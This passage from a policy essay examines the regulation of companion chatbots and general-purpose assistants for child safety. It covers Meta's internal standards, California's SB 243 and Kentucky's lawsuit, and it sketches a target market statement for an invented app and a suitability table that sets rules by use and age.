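The written standards did make it easier to hold Meta to account afterwards. Reporters could show that staff had marked bad conversations as acceptable in advance, when the company could otherwise have blamed them on an unpredictable model. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published a letter arguing that Meta had revised the rules only because of Reuters, and that this showed it had no regard for child safety. In the same month, 44 state attorneys general warned 13 technology companies that they would take action if the companies failed to protect children, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn.

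Meta declined to give Reuters the revised standards, so outsiders couldn't check what had replaced the deleted passages. Reporters had found the problem only because they obtained a private document. Australian target market determinations, by contrast, are public.

A company that expects the public to read its standards may write fewer examples and leave its staff to guess. Requiring companies to file their standards confidentially with a regulator would reduce this problem, provided the regulator's staff read them.

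### The laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was written for companion chatbots. As enacted, it requires operators to publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal users, and to disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell the user that she is talking to an AI
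- remind her at least every three hours to take a break
- take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions that she engage in sexual conduct

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law doesn't bar minors from companion chatbots or require an age check, and its extra duties depend on whether the operator "knows" a user is a minor. A company that investigates its users' ages therefore takes on more duties than one that accepts whatever birthdate they enter. Canada's questionnaire creates the same problem by giving a lower risk score to departments that don't know the answer. The reminders to take a break may also come too late for some users. Garcia told the Senate that people reportedly spent an average of more than two hours a day on Character.AI. Someone who chatted for two and a half hours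 in one sitting might see no reminder.

Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have suicide protocols and to regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a person, whatever the user's age. Chatbot safety laws in more states are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026). The law firm Keller and Heckman believes some of the new state laws on children's internet use could be challenged for forcing companies to publish particular messages.

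States can also use older laws. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls Kentucky's case the first state action against an AI chatbot. The case relies heavily on the state's general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which carries penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. A duty to define a target market would apply before launch, whereas a case like Kentucky's starts after people have used the product and requires the state to prove what the company did wrong.

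### A target market statement for a companion app

Suppose a small company is about to launch Lantern, an invented app in which users talk to fictional characters who remember earlier conversations. Its target market statement might read:

> Lantern is for adults who want fictional conversation as entertainment. It is unsuitable for anyone who is under 18, wants therapy or medical advice, is having suicidal thoughts, or is losing touch with reality. We will offer it only in app stores that rate it 18+, and only to people who pass an age check that does not rely on a declared birthdate. We will not advertise it on services aimed at teenagers, and no character may claim to be human or a qualified professional. If a user shows signs of crisis, the character will stop the role-play and offer a helpline. We will review Lantern within ten business days if more than 1% of a monthly sample of users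 appear to be under 18, more than 0.2% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, or more than 5% use it for over three hours a day. We will do the same if we learn of a death or serious injury that may involve it. If we miss the deadline, we will accept no new users until we finish the review.

This would be far more useful than Character.AI's changing age limits, because staff could check every condition and a regulator could compare the triggers with the company's own figures. The ten-day deadline and the stop on new users come from the Australian rules.

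Excluding people in crisis is the hardest part to apply. Users could easily lie when asked about suicidal thoughts at sign-up, and someone who is well when she joins may be ill six months later. The company therefore needs a rule for what the product does when a user is in crisis, as well as one for who may join. Suddenly ending a conversation could hurt a user who has come to depend on the character, so the company should work with clinicians before launch to test different ways of ending one.

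The 1% trigger also depends on who responds. If Lantern asks 2,000 randomly chosen users for stronger proof of age, most of the minors among them will ignore the request rather than send a passport showing they are 15. The company should report how many people didn't respond, or it could find no minors and conclude that the check was working.

The statement still isn't a full trade-off record, because it leaves out the people who lose from the company's choices, including adults whom the age check rejects and 17-year-olds who might have used Lantern harmlessly. It also omits the company's own interest. If Lantern earns more from users who stay longer, the record should state that the three-hour trigger affects some of the users who bring in the most revenue.

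### The same exercise for a general-purpose assistant

Now suppose the company makes an assistant that can answer questions, write code, help with homework and talk about almost anything. The company might begin, "This product is for people aged 13 and over who want help with information, writing and everyday tasks." That describes nearly everyone with a phone, so it is too broad, like the PPI lender's "borrowers who want peace of mind".

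The company could try to narrow the statement by excluding some people, but the right exclusions depend on what those people are doing. A 15-year-old can reasonably ask the assistant for help with algebra, but she shouldn't be able to start a romantic role-play later that evening from the same account. Excluding her from the assistant would also deny her help with algebra. Excluding anyone with suicidal thoughts could be worse, because the assistant might be the first to suggest that they call a helpline.

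Good results in one use can also create risks in another. Common Sense Media warned in a November 2025 review, which Kentucky quotes in its complaint, that teenagers who find chatbots reliable for homework may trust them just as much on mental health. A target market statement that listed "students" as suitable users would not capture this risk.

Distribution conditions are also difficult. Other companies may pay to build products on the same model, including companion apps. The developer is then a manufacturer with many distributors, and it may know little about their users. It could require each companion app to have its own statement and report its results, but it would have to check those reports. Australian fund issuers often failed to do this with financial advisers.

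A more workable approach is to define suitability for each use and group of users.

| Use | Adults | Ages 13–17 | Users showing signs of crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra homework | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Questions about medicines | Allow | General information only | No information on harmful doses |
| Talking through a break-up | Allow | Allow, and suggest talking to someone they know | Offer a helpline and encourage them to contact someone |
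| Romantic role-play | Only if the user asks for it | Refuse | Refuse |

With 50 uses and three groups, the company would have 150 decisions to justify. It would still need a default for uses that nobody had predicted, and a trigger for reviewing any that became common, as personal advice did on ChatGPT. The company would also have to identify each user's group, and every error in its age check would lead it to apply the wrong group's decisions from the table.

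Some of these decisions would be difficult even with perfect information. If the assistant refuses to discuss sex with anyone under 18, it protects some children from inappropriate conversations but may turn away a 16-year-old with a question about contraception. The company could separate health information from role-play, though some conversations would contain both. The company would then have to test how often the model confused the two and decide which mistake was worse.

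Meta's standards were already a document of this kind. They described acceptable behaviour use by use, sometimes with different rules for different ages, and staff used them to train the product. A general-purpose assistant probably needs a similarly detailed document rather than a one-paragraph statement. But a regulator checking such a document would have to read the individual examples, because someone could truthfully have summarised Meta's standards as including protections for children under 13.
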